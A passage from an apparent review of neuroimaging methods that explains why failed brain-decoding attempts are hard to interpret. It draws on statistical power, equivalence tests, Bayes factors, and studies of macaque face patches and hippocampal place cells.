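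The threshold is high in small experiments because guessing can produce high scores. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites a demonstration by Combrisson and Jerbi in which various classifiers reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets with uninformative labels, where chance was 50%.

The table also makes small experiments look better than they are. Every row uses a true accuracy of 55%, but a classifier with fewer training trials usually learns worse weights. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) point out in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* that limited training data bring accuracy closer to chance. Collecting more trials therefore improves the classifier and makes the test of its accuracy more precise.

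The trials in a real scan are not fully independent, and cross-validation reuses the same trials for training and testing. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, reviewed cross-validation in brain imaging and found typical confidence intervals of 10%. Errors of that size make an effect of five percentage points easy to miss.

Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding*, show that too few trials can hide a real effect. They reanalysed MEG recordings from 18 people who each saw 1,600 red or green shapes. With all the data, a linear classifier could clearly tell the two colours apart. When the researchers kept only the first 160 trials per person, the evidence for decoding was insufficient even at the time point where decoding had been best, whether they included 6, 12 or all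 18 people. With 400 trials per person, the conclusions were similar to those from the full dataset. The researchers infer that the number of trials matters at least as much as the number of participants. A study with 160 trials per person could have reported a null result for colour, and adding a few more volunteers would probably not have corrected it.

### Whether the representation leaves a trace

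Enough trials can overcome noise, the only obstacle considered so far. But no number of trials will help if the brain represents something in a way that the method cannot detect. The neurons that carry the information may be too finely mixed for a scanner to separate, the information may be in a format that a linear classifier cannot read, or the brain may hold it for a while without ongoing firing.

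Let m be the probability that the representation, if it exists, leaves any trace that the method can read. If there is no trace, the classifier can succeed only by luck, with probability α. The sensitivity becomes

s = m × power + (1 − m) × α.

If m is 0.5 and power is 95%, s is only 0.50, and the probability that the representation is present after a null result is 0.34 instead of 0.05. More trials barely help, because even with unlimited trials and perfect power, the probability approaches p(1 − m)/[p(1 − m) + (1 − p)], which is 0.33 here. The next table gives the probability that the representation is present after a null result for several values of m, again with p at 0.5 and α at 0.05.

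| | 40 trials | 400 trials | 1,100 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| m = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| m = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| m = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Two researchers can accept every number in a paper and still disagree about what its null result shows, because they disagree about m, the chance that the method would pick up the code. A researcher who puts m at 0.2 learns almost nothing from the result, however large the study. Someone who puts it at 0.9 can reasonably conclude from the same data that the representation is probably absent.

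For the same reason, repeating the experiment with the same method adds little. Suppose m is 0.5 and two experiments with 95% power both fail. If they use the same method, and the trace is readable in both experiments or in neither, the second failure lowers the probability of the representation only from 0.34 to 0.33. If the second experiment uses a method whose blind spots are unrelated to those of the first, also with m at 0.5, the probability falls to 0.22. Different methods can share blind spots, though. fMRI and MEG both combine the activity of many neurons, so both could miss a finely mixed code.

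The prior probability, p, matters as well. For orientation in V1, the earlier electrode recordings justified a high p. If p is 0.9, a null result with m at 0.5 and 95% power lowers the probability only to 0.83, so a scientist who still believed in orientation coding after such a failure would be reasoning correctly.

### Positive controls

The value of m is partly a judgement, but a positive control can inform it. Researchers apply the same method to information they know is present, and if the method finds it, m for similar information should go up.

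Suppose a researcher thinks the method is equally likely to be well suited to the region's code (m = 0.9) or badly suited (m = 0.1), so m averages 0.5. She then runs a control with 95% power on a closely similar kind of information.

- If the control succeeds, m rises to about 0.79. A null result for the target then leaves the representation with a probability of 0.20.
- If the control fails, m drops to about 0.21, and the same null result leaves it at 0.44.
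- If the control would have succeeded just as often with a badly suited method, m stays at 0.5 and the probability at 0.34.

The last case is common because the easiest controls to run are often unlike the target. For example, a classifier can usually detect from activity in visual cortex whether a picture was on the screen. This shows that the scanner worked and the labels were in the right order, but the difference in activity is so large that the classifier could detect it even if the scanner could not resolve the patterns that distinguish one picture from another.

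*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends a control that needs no brain data. The researcher replaces the recordings with noise-free numbers computed from the experimental design, such as the condition labels, and runs the full analysis on them. If the analysis cannot find an effect in data that contain only that effect, the design and the analysis are unsuited to each other. This control takes little effort and catches mistakes, but passing it gives no information about m, because m depends on neurons and instruments.

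A control in another region can mislead too. In Seymour and colleagues' experiment with rotating dots, decoding worked much better in V1 than in V5/MT+, the brain's motion area, so anyone who had used V1 as the control would have overestimated how well the method worked in V5/MT+. A control in the same region can also mislead. Even if a picture can be decoded from a region while a person is looking at it, it might not be decodable while the person is remembering it, because the brain may store memories differently.

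The control should also be about as hard to decode as the target. A classifier may need only a few dozen trials to reach 90% accuracy on the control. If the target would produce an accuracy of 55%, success on the control raises m without showing that the experiment had enough power to detect the target.

The best controls therefore match the target in region, timing, number of trials, expected strength and the arrangement of the neurons that carry the information. Few experiments have such a control, because a researcher who knew enough about the target to match it would have little need to decode it. The nearest substitute is often a comparison across species. Researchers first use electrodes to establish what the neurons in an animal's brain region encode, then try to decode the same thing from the corresponding human region with a scanner. The result bears directly on m, provided the two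 species use similar codes.

Experiments that silence a brain region need positive controls for the same reason. When Katz and colleagues silenced LIP, their free-choice task served as one.

### Why a non-significant result is not a result at chance

Standard tests start from the null hypothesis that accuracy is at chance and compute the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the observed one. Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05. If it is above 0.05, they fail to reject the null hypothesis, but this does not confirm it. When accuracy really is at chance, every p-value is about equally likely however many trials the experiment has, so high p-values do not become more common as the evidence for chance builds up.

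In Haxby and colleagues' data, 70% accuracy for shoes in one region was not reliably above chance, while 69% accuracy for scissors in another region was. It would be odd to conclude that the first region lacks information about shoes while the second has information about scissors.

The label "not significant" also covers very different results. With 400 trials and a significance threshold of 217 correct answers, scores of 200 and 216 are both null. But a score of 200 is 7.5 times as probable under guessing as under a true accuracy of 55%, while a score of 216 is 3.3 times as probable under 55% as under guessing. If the representation had a 50% chance of being present before the test, its probability is 0.12 after the first score and 0.77 after the second. The figure of 0.27 in the first table applies only to someone who knows that the result was null but doesn't know the score.

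Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, measured how much this matters in cancer research. A large project had repeated experiments on published effects, including 15 that it treated as null. It counted a repetition as successful if both the original and the new result were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met this standard. Pawel and colleagues object that researchers can nearly always meet it by making the second study small enough. They reanalysed the data with an equivalence test and a Bayes factor, which can both provide evidence for absence. Four of the 15 succeeded by the equivalence test and only one by the Bayes factor. For most of the rest, the data were inconclusive.

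### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The researcher first chooses a margin, Δ, below which an effect is too small to matter. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, in *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, call this margin the smallest effect size of interest. The researcher then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction, usually by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

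Only the upper limit on accuracy matters, because a true accuracy below chance would not make sense as an amount of information. Suppose a classifier gets exactly half of 400 independent trials right. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 54%, so the researcher can reject a true accuracy of 55% but not one of 53%. With 20 correct answers out of 40, the limit is about 63%. She would need about 1,700 trials to reject a true accuracy of 52%, even if the classifier scored exactly 50%.

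Choosing the margin is the hard part. Pawel and colleagues used 0.74 standard deviations, which the statistical literature already describes as liberal. For 11 of the 15 null results to pass, they would have needed margins above two standard deviations. They recommend that people who know the subject set the margin before seeing the data.

In brain imaging, even an expert may struggle to do this. An accuracy of 52% would be negligible for a brain-computer interface, but if a voxel mixes the signals of a million cells, it could reflect neurons that distinguish the two gratings almost perfectly. No margin on the classifier's accuracy translates directly into an amount of information in the neurons. A successful equivalence test therefore shows that this classifier can get very little from the recorded signal, but any conclusion about the neurons still depends on m.

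### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the data are ten times as probable under chance as under the alternative, the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of chance. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong, while a value near 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis. Keysers, Gazzola and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence*, recommend the method to neuroscientists because, unlike a non-significant p-value, it can show whether the data support the absence of an effect or are too few to tell.

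The alternative hypothesis has to specify how large the effect would be, because how much a failed decoding attempt counts against a representation can depend heavily on that size. Suppose a classifier gets 208 of 400 trials right, or 52%. This result favours chance over a true accuracy of 70% by more than a trillion to one, but over a true accuracy of 55% by only 1.5 to 1. It favours a true accuracy of 52% over chance by 1.4 to 1.

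In practice researchers use a range of effect sizes, each weighted by how plausible it seemed before the experiment. This weighting is the prior for the effect size, and it is separate from p, the prior probability that the representation is present. Teichmann and colleagues tested several such priors on their recordings of coloured shapes. They expressed the effect as δ, the average difference between accuracy and chance divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across participants.

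The time before each shape appeared was a natural negative control, because there was no colour to decode yet. Accuracy still sometimes rose slightly above 50%. In a selection of their earlier studies, the largest δ before the stimulus averaged 0.39 and reached 0.5 in some analyses, compared with an average of 1.91 after the stimulus. They therefore recommend an alternative hypothesis that covers only effects of 0.5 or more. With this alternative, the Bayes factors correctly gave strong support for chance before the stimulus. The support was weaker when the alternative started at 0 or 0.2.

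Because of the gap, a small but real effect can count as evidence for chance. If accuracies have a standard deviation of four percentage points across participants, a δ of 0.5 corresponds to an average of 52%, and the test can support chance even if the true average is 51%. In simulations with true effects between 0 and 0.5, small samples usually gave inconclusive Bayes factors, and larger samples sometimes did too.

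Teichmann and colleagues also report that without the gap it was almost impossible to find substantial evidence for chance, even when the simulated effect was exactly zero. Keysers and colleagues got more encouraging results from simulations with a standard prior that also starts at zero. When there was no effect, 86% of their simulated datasets with 100 subjects gave a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of absence, as did 40% of those with five subjects. The two groups may have required different strengths of evidence, but the disagreement is a reason for researchers to simulate their own design before relying on either result.

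Some critics think Bayes factors make the problem worse. *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* argues that the usual "default" alternatives can favour the null hypothesis even when the data are consistent with medium to large effects. The research blog Data Colada warns that a default Bayes factor can make uninformative results look like support for the null hypothesis. The example with 208 correct answers shows how this can happen. The Bayes factor favours chance partly because the default alternative gives some weight to large effects that the data rule out, and so predicts the data less well.

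As critics point out, a Bayes factor in favour of chance does not establish that there is no effect. It depends on the choice of prior, but equivalence tests depend just as much on the choice of margin. For a null decoding result, the accuracy and its confidence interval are the most useful information, because readers can compare them with whatever effect they think a representation would have produced. Researchers who also report a Bayes factor should show how it changes with the prior.

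### Accuracies below chance

A classifier sometimes scores well below 50%. Noise explains many of these cases, since a classifier whose true accuracy is 50% should score below that about as often as above it. When the scores are consistently low, Allefeld and colleagues suspect that the training and test data come from different distributions, which violates an assumption of cross-validation.

Görgen and colleagues give an example with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, the standard precaution against order effects. Suppose the brain does not distinguish A from B, but the measurement is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second. The two conditions then have the same average over the four runs, and an ordinary t-test correctly finds no difference.

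If the researcher leaves out a run in which A came first, A came first in only one of the three remaining runs. The measurements of A in those runs are 10, 20 and 20, and those of B are 20, 10 and 10, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the run left out, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. This happens whichever run the researcher leaves out, so the accuracy is 0%.

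An accuracy of 0% is clearly not an ordinary null result, but the same flaw can also hide a real effect. Suppose that condition B truly raises the measurement by 4. The classifier now gets every trial right in the two runs where A came first and every trial wrong in the two where B came first. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, which makes the information seem to be missing even though the brain responds differently to the two conditions on every trial.

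Görgen and colleagues add that more participants or more runs per participant would not solve the problem, but many more data points within each run would help. They recommend applying the same analysis to variables such as trial order and reaction time. In their example, reaction times also depend only on trial order. A t-test on them finds no effect, so the researcher wrongly concludes that order does not affect the analysis. The cross-validated classifier, applied to the same reaction times, would also score 0% and reveal the problem.

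### What a group test shows about individuals

Most decoding studies compute an accuracy for each participant and use a t-test to check whether the group average is above chance. Psychologists borrowed this procedure from studies of average activation, where it supports conclusions about the typical person. Allefeld and colleagues argue that it doesn't support such conclusions in decoding studies.

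In a study of activation, the difference between two conditions can be positive in some people and negative in others, so the average can be zero even when individual effects are large. True decoding accuracy cannot fall below chance, because a classifier can use a difference in either direction and nobody carries negative information. The true average can therefore be at chance only if everyone is at chance, which makes the null hypothesis of the t-test that no one in the population carries the information. Rejecting it shows that some people do, perhaps only a small minority.

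Their simulations confirmed this. In samples of 17 people, the t-test on accuracies became *more* likely to reach significance as the differences in activation became less consistent from person to person, while an ordinary test of average activation became less likely to.

Allefeld and colleagues propose replacing the t-test with an estimate of how common the information is across people. One method uses the lowest decoding accuracy in the sample. If even that is well above chance, the information must be widespread. They applied this method to scans of 12 people who had viewed objects from four categories. Its first step, which tests whether anyone carries the information, gave a positive result in about 27% of the voxels they examined, compared with about 14% for the t-test. A researcher who used only the t-test would have reported null results across a large area where another test of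 the same hypothesis found information in the same data.

A group average can be non-significant even when the information is present in a minority of participants. Suppose 4 of 20 participants have a true accuracy of 60% and the others are at chance (50%). The group average is 52%, and with 100 test trials per person, a t-test would miss the effect more than half the time. Testing each person separately would detect each of the four with a probability of about 62%, but would also produce perhaps one false positive among the rest. Nakuci (2024) expects such individual differences to be common, with many areas predicting behaviour in certain people but not in the group, and notes that finding them takes a lot of statistical power.

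Even if a test never misses the information, 12 null results are not enough, at the usual 95% level, to exclude the possibility that about a fifth of the population carries it. If 22% of people carried it, a random sample of 12 would include no carriers about 5% of the time. If each test has a sensitivity of 64%, the share that cannot be excluded rises to about a third.

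## Neural codes that brain imaging cannot resolve

A scanner adds together the signals of neurons that respond to different things, so m, the probability that a representation leaves a readable trace, can be very low. In a few brain regions, electrodes have shown what the neurons encode, and researchers can check how much of it a scanner picks up.

### From spikes to a voxel value

*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013), a doctoral thesis, traces the steps between a neuron's spikes and the number that a scanner assigns to a voxel. Active neurons release glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between cells. Glutamate prompts neurons and the support cells around them to send chemical messengers to the muscle around small arteries. The arteries widen, blood flows faster, and more oxygen arrives than the neurons use. The extra blood flushes away some of the haemoglobin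 that has given up its oxygen. That form of haemoglobin weakens the magnetic signal, so the signal rises when less of it is present.

A voxel's value roughly reflects the total activity nearby, regardless of which neurons produced it.

Suppose two voxels contain 100 neurons each. Half of the 200 neurons prefer face A and half prefer face B. Each neuron fires 10 spikes per second to the face it prefers and 2 to the other. For simplicity, we treat a voxel's value as the total firing rate of its neurons.

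| Arrangement of the neurons | Voxel 1, face A | Voxel 1, face B | Voxel 2, face A | Voxel 2, face B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered: all A-neurons in voxel 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Scattered evenly: 50 of each kind in both voxels | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Scattered at random: 55 A-neurons in voxel 1, 45 in voxel 2 | 640 | 560 | 560 | 640 |

Recording these neurons one at a time with an electrode would yield the same information in all three arrangements, but the scanner's result depends on where the neurons lie. If each voxel's value also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 200, a linear classifier identifies the face 99.8% of the time when the neurons are clustered, 61% when they are scattered at random and 50% when they are scattered evenly.

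Accuracy in a real scan would be lower than 61%, because chance imbalances shrink as voxels contain more neurons. The share of A-neurons typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points in a voxel of 100 neurons, but by only 0.05 points in a voxel of a million. With noise in the same proportion to the signal, accuracy from two such voxels drops to 50.1%. Even an ideal classifier that combined 200 of them would get only about 51% right. Some researchers once attributed orientation decoding in V1 to chance imbalances of this kind, but V1 neurons with similar preferences are at least grouped in columns. Where neighbouring neurons have unrelated preferences, a scan contains very little signal to decode.

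### Face identity in the macaque

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) directly compared single-unit recording with fMRI in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. Macaques have small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more to faces than to other things. The researchers studied the middle patches ML and MF, which they pooled, and two patches further forward, AL and AM. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) summarises the design in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*. The monkeys saw five men's faces, each from five viewpoints. The researchers recorded from electrodes in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one monkey was in both groups.

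Dubois's thesis describes an earlier version in more detail, with four faces and two scanned monkeys. The scans were good, with voxels 1 millimetre on a side and a contrast agent in the blood that roughly tripled the contrast relative to the noise. Dubois applied the same kind of linear classifier to the voxels and to the neurons' firing rates.

| | ML and MF | AL | AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the analysis | 68 | 105 | 159 |
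| Viewpoint, from neurons | above chance | above chance | above chance |
| Identity, from neurons | above chance | above chance | almost perfect |
| Viewpoint, from fMRI | above chance | above chance | above chance |
| Identity, from fMRI | one face, in one monkey | one face, in one monkey | not above chance |
| Neighbouring neurons share viewpoint preferences | strongly | strongly | weakly |
| Neighbouring neurons share identity preferences | not detectably | not detectably | weakly |

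The classifier could pick out one face in one monkey's scans, that of an older man whose photographs were visibly brighter than the rest. Dubois attributes the success to their brightness. He tried larger and smaller patches and several ways of selecting voxels, but still could not decode face identity.

A researcher with only the scans might have concluded that AM represents the direction a face is pointing but not whose face it is. That would have been badly wrong, because the neurons in AM do carry information about identity.

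Viewpoint is an unusually good positive control here because it was tested with the same patches, scans and images. Neurons in AL respond similarly to left and right profiles, so a classifier that uses their firing rates tends to confuse the two. The classifier that used the scans confused them too. Across all pairs of viewpoints, the rank correlation between the two classifiers' mistakes in AL was 0.78 in one monkey and 0.79 in the other. The scans evidently captured something about how these neurons respond, not just that a picture was on the screen.

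Dubois also measured how much the responses to each pair of images differed, in both the neurons and the scans. The two sets of differences were correlated. The correlation hardly changed when he shuffled the identities, but fell to chance when he shuffled the viewpoints. So nearly all the information the scans shared with the neurons was about viewpoint.

### Whether clustering explains the failure

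Noise does not seem to explain the failure to decode identity, although scans are noisier towards the front of the temporal lobe, where identity coding is strongest. The signal in one monkey's AM was about as clean as the signal in the other monkey's ML, MF and AL, where viewpoint decoding worked. Noise also cannot explain why viewpoint decoding succeeded within AL while identity decoding failed there.

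A code can also be hard to detect if only a few neurons respond strongly to each stimulus, because a few neurons barely affect the blood supply. Dubois measured this sparseness and found that responses became sparser towards the front of the brain. However, identity coding was no sparser than viewpoint coding, and in AL viewpoint coding was slightly sparser.

The remaining possible explanation was the arrangement of the neurons. Dubois checked whether neurons recorded within a millimetre of each other, about the width of a voxel, had similar preferences. In AL, nearby neurons had similar preferences for viewpoint but not for identity, which is the pattern one would predict from the decoding results.

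The explanation fits AL better than AM. In AM, preferences for viewpoint and identity were only weakly clustered, yet the classifier could decode viewpoint. Perhaps a small difference in clustering is enough to make viewpoint decodable, or perhaps a change of viewpoint alters the responses of more neurons, and by a larger amount, than a change of identity does.

The number of trials also matters. In the thesis version, each monkey saw about 100 blocks of images, and guessing among four faces gives 25% accuracy. A test on 100 independent blocks would miss a true accuracy of 40% only about 6% of the time, but it would miss a true accuracy of 30% about 70% of the time. These scans are therefore good evidence that identity left no strong trace, but much weaker evidence that it left no trace at all. The published study, with more animals and a fifth face, reached the same result.

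Another weakness is that most of the neurons and most of the scans came from different monkeys. Dubois partly addressed this with recordings from 28 AM neurons in one of the scanned monkeys. Those neurons carried information about both viewpoint and identity.

### A method with a different blind spot

Brain imagers can also look for mixed populations of neurons by using adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less when a stimulus is repeated. Suppose a voxel contains 50 neurons that prefer face A and 50 that prefer face B, and seeing A halves the later firing of the neurons that prefer it. Showing A again then produces a total of 350 instead of 600, while switching to B produces 550. The voxel's response now differs between the faces, even though its neurons are perfectly mixed.

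*Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, a guide for researchers, describes a study that compared decoding with adaptation in a region that processes the shape of objects. One part of the region showed adaptation effects and another part allowed decoding. The experimenters interpreted this to mean that decoding is more sensitive to narrowly tuned neurons that cluster by preference, while adaptation is more sensitive to broadly tuned neurons that do not cluster. If they are right, adaptation is a natural second test after a failed decoding attempt, because it might detect a scattered code that decoding missed.

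Dubois reports such a test on the face patches. The monkeys saw blocks in which identity, viewpoint, both or neither varied. If a patch contains neurons tuned to identity, its response should be stronger when the identity keeps changing. Neither identity nor viewpoint had a consistent effect in the two monkeys. Because the method also missed viewpoint, which recordings from neurons and decoding had both shown to be there, the result for identity is almost no evidence against an identity code. Dubois thinks the experiment was probably too small.

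### Faces in the human brain

fMRI can sometimes reveal whose face a person is looking at. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, analysed scans of 17 Israelis who looked at photographs of two politicians, Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. A classifier could distinguish the two men using activity in the fusiform face area, although the voxels were larger than those in the macaque study.

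Decoding failed in every other face-preferring area they examined, including one in the anterior temporal lobe that may be the human counterpart of AM. This is only weak evidence that those areas don't represent identity. The researchers could locate the anterior temporal area in only 11 people on the right side and 7 on the left, and scanner artefacts are severe in that part of the brain. Most participants contributed 40 blocks for the classifier, and because 12 areas were tested, a result had to reach a p-value of 0.004. Axelrod and Yovel note that some earlier studies had decoded identity in the fusiform or anterior temporal areas and others had failed to.

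The successful decoding in the fusiform area should also be interpreted cautiously. Axelrod and Yovel compared the two sets of photographs pixel by pixel and found no systematic difference, but the classifier may have used some other difference between the two men, such as their age.

How far the macaque result applies to humans depends on which human area corresponds to which macaque patch. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* reviews the disagreement. One study suggests that AL corresponds to the fusiform face area because both respond similarly to left and right profiles, though others suspect that this similarity merely reflects simple features of the images. On another view, ML corresponds to the back of the fusiform area and AL to the front. If AL does correspond to the fusiform area, fMRI can distinguish faces in the human region but not in the macaque one,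 perhaps because human neurons are more clustered or because the faces shown to people were famous.

Dubois had run into the same difficulty in people before he studied macaques. Electrode recordings in patients had shown that neurons in the right amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, respond more strongly to animals than to people or landmarks. He scanned volunteers while they viewed the same pictures. Unlike the neurons, the amygdala on both sides of the brain responded strongly to faces in the scans, and its response to animals was weak or missing. A classifier could identify a picture's category almost perfectly from activity in the ventral visual pathway but not at all from activity in the amygdala. The usual explanation for such mismatches is that the scanner signal reflects a region's input more than its spikes. But the slow electrical signals in the patients' amygdalas,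 which should follow the input, did not show the large response to faces either.

### Place cells in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure that memory depends on, contains place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. Researchers have found them in rodents and people using electrodes, and can work out where an animal is by recording from enough of them. Few place cells fire at any one time, and neighbouring cells do not fire for neighbouring places. On the reasoning above, a scanner should not be able to decode location from their activity.

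Four studies nevertheless reported decoding a person's location in a virtual environment from fMRI of the hippocampus. Nolan, Vromen and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*, found that all four left visual differences between the locations, such as a landmark in view on the way there or a different panorama at each place. A classifier could therefore have decoded what people saw instead of where they were.

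Some of the statistics were also faulty. Test data had leaked into training, and at least one analysis treated overlapping groups of voxels as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Studies also usually split the trials into training and test sets only once, so the accuracy depends partly on which trials end up in each set. Nolan and colleagues estimated that ignoring this could raise the false positive rate in their own data from 5% to 7.8%.

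They designed an experiment without the visual differences. Eighteen people learned the layout of a circular virtual arena with two unmarked target locations, 10 virtual metres apart. Each trial began in front of one of four landmarks. The landmarks then turned into identical blanks, and the program moved the person along a curved path to one of the targets for six seconds. All 24 paths were equally long, so neither the starting point nor the duration indicated the destination. On arrival, the person answered either "Yellow?" or "Blue?", the names of the two targets. The program chose the question at random, so the button press did not reveal the location.

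People answered correctly 96.4% of the time, so they knew where they were. The classifier did no better than chance in the right hippocampus, where the researchers thought a place code most likely. Decoding also failed in the left hippocampus, and it failed when the researchers cleaned the data differently, averaged over longer periods or used a nonlinear classifier.

With 120 trials per person, a true accuracy of 55% would reach significance in a single participant only about a quarter of the time. The more persuasive evidence is that the results did not lean toward successful decoding. Nolan and colleagues searched four regions with small spheres of voxels and, in each region, compared the best accuracy for the correct labels with the best accuracies for shuffled labels. The correct labels beat the shuffled ones on average 41% to 45% of the time, depending on the region, whereas a weak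 signal should have pushed these figures above 50%.

The title of their paper denies only that the code is detectable with fMRI, not that it exists. Electrode recordings had already shown that people have place cells, so the null result mostly lowers one's estimate of m.

Even the narrower claim goes a little beyond the data. As a positive control, Nolan and colleagues used the same method to distinguish navigating from resting, which probably differ much more than two places do. They also acknowledge that moving people passively may degrade place codes, so the neurons themselves may have carried less information than usual. Several of the earlier studies had the same limitation.

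### What smaller voxels can recover

Better scanners will make some currently undetectable codes detectable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mesoscale functional organization of face and body areas in the macaque brain*, scanned macaques with voxels of 0.22 cubic millimetres, less than a quarter of the volume of those in Dubois's experiments. They found that areas preferring faces, bodies or objects are divided into smaller clusters with distinct responses, arranged similarly across animals. Recordings from single neurons in a body-preferring area confirmed the clusters. An older scan of these areas could therefore have produced a null result because its voxels were too large to resolve this organisation.

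The new scans found clusters, however, while Dubois found no clusters for identity in AL. Smaller voxels help much less when a code is scattered at random. A smaller voxel contains fewer neurons, so chance imbalances among them are proportionally larger, but its signal is also weaker. If most of the noise comes from the scanner and is independent between voxels, the two effects cancel, and dividing a region into more voxels leaves the total information about the same. The classifier also has to learn more weights from the same number of trials.

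Researchers still need electrodes to study such codes, and they can now use them inside the scanner. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* reports doing this in two macaque face patches, including AM, but the animals sat in the dark, so the experiment did not test face identity. If researchers showed the animals faces, they could use the same method to compare a voxel's response with the responses of neurons inside it at the same moment.

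## Information in a format the classifier cannot read

Better recordings cannot fix every failed decoding attempt. Even if a researcher could record the activity of every neuron in a region without noise, her classifier might miss information because of how the neurons encode it.

The smallest example has two units, each either on (1) or off (0). All four patterns are equally common, and the researcher wants to decode whether exactly one unit is on.

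| Unit 1 (x₁) | Unit 2 (x₂) | Exactly one on? | Product x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

Together the units determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it. Each unit alone carries none, because it is on half the time under either label. The average pattern is (0.5, 0.5) under both labels, so comparing the averages shows no difference.

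A linear classifier fails too. To output "yes" when only unit 1 is on, it must have a weight w₁ that exceeds the threshold θ. To output "yes" when only unit 2 is on, it must have a weight w₂ that exceeds θ. To output "no" when both units are off, it must have a θ of at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the classifier wrongly outputs "yes" when both units are on. Swapping the two sides of the threshold leads to the same contradiction.

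The best linear rules get three of the four patterns right, for example by answering "yes" whenever at least one unit is on. Standard training methods do not find such a rule. With equal numbers of all four patterns, logistic regression, a common linear classifier, gives both units a weight of zero and so does no better than guessing.

If the researcher includes the product of the two units' activities as a third measurement, the classifier can read the label. The sum in the last column is 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every case correctly.

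A similar problem arises when a monkey searches for an object. To recognise its target, its brain has to combine what it is looking for with what it is looking at. If there are only two possible objects, the answer is "yes" when the object it sees is the one it wants, which is the two-unit problem with the labels swapped. In one set of recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the pathway for recognising objects, most of the information about a match seemed to lie in the spread of the responses and not in their averages. The same is true of the two units. Their sum averages 1 under both labels, but it is always 1 when exactly one unit is on and either 0 or 2 otherwise. A linear classifier detected matches far better after a model applied a nonlinear step to the IT responses.

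However, Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, found that a linear classifier could read a match signal in IT. Their two monkeys searched for objects that varied in position, size and background. A linear test may therefore work better on some tasks than on others, even within one brain area.

### Why most researchers still use linear classifiers

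The usual defence of linear classifiers is that one downstream neuron could do the same job. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) made this idea part of a theory of vision. It treats each glimpse as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each of the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the retina. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels across a curved surface. A second face has its own surface, and in the retina the two are like sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets do not cross, so the retina has the information needed to tell the faces apart, but no flat boundary separates them. The theory holds that each stage of the visual pathway flattens the surfaces further, a process the paper calls untangling, until a flat boundary can separate them.

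Their main evidence comes from recordings of about 200 IT neurons in monkeys. Within 300 milliseconds of an image appearing, linear classifiers could accurately identify the category of the object, even though its position and size varied. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of V1 neurons.

The failure in V1 is informative because the classifiers were limited. Classifiers that could untangle the surfaces themselves might have succeeded on both populations, and the comparison would not have revealed any difference in format. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the V1 neurons were simulated. Also, 200 of them may cover too little of the image, since each responds to only a small part of it.

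Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, also call information explicit if a linear step can read it, but they add that information a simple nonlinear decoder can read, such as one with a quadratic boundary, might count too. The label in the two-unit example is explicit only by the looser standard.

Researchers also prefer linear classifiers for a practical reason. A linear classifier for 100 voxels needs 100 weights and a threshold. Including the product of every pair of voxels adds 4,950 weights, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred trials. A flexible classifier can therefore fail where a linear one succeeds. When Nolan and colleagues tried a nonlinear classifier on the hippocampus, they had only 120 trials per person, so its failure added little evidence beyond the linear classifier's failure.

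In experiments, linear decoders often perform about as well as nonlinear ones, and sometimes better. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) reports that linear mappings consistently outperformed small nonlinear networks on fMRI data. It attributes this partly to small datasets and partly to the way a scan averages neural signals. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear classifiers on neural activity from individual brain regions. The two identified the type of trial almost equally well, and the linear classifiers did slightly better when the researchers compressed the activity to three dimensions.

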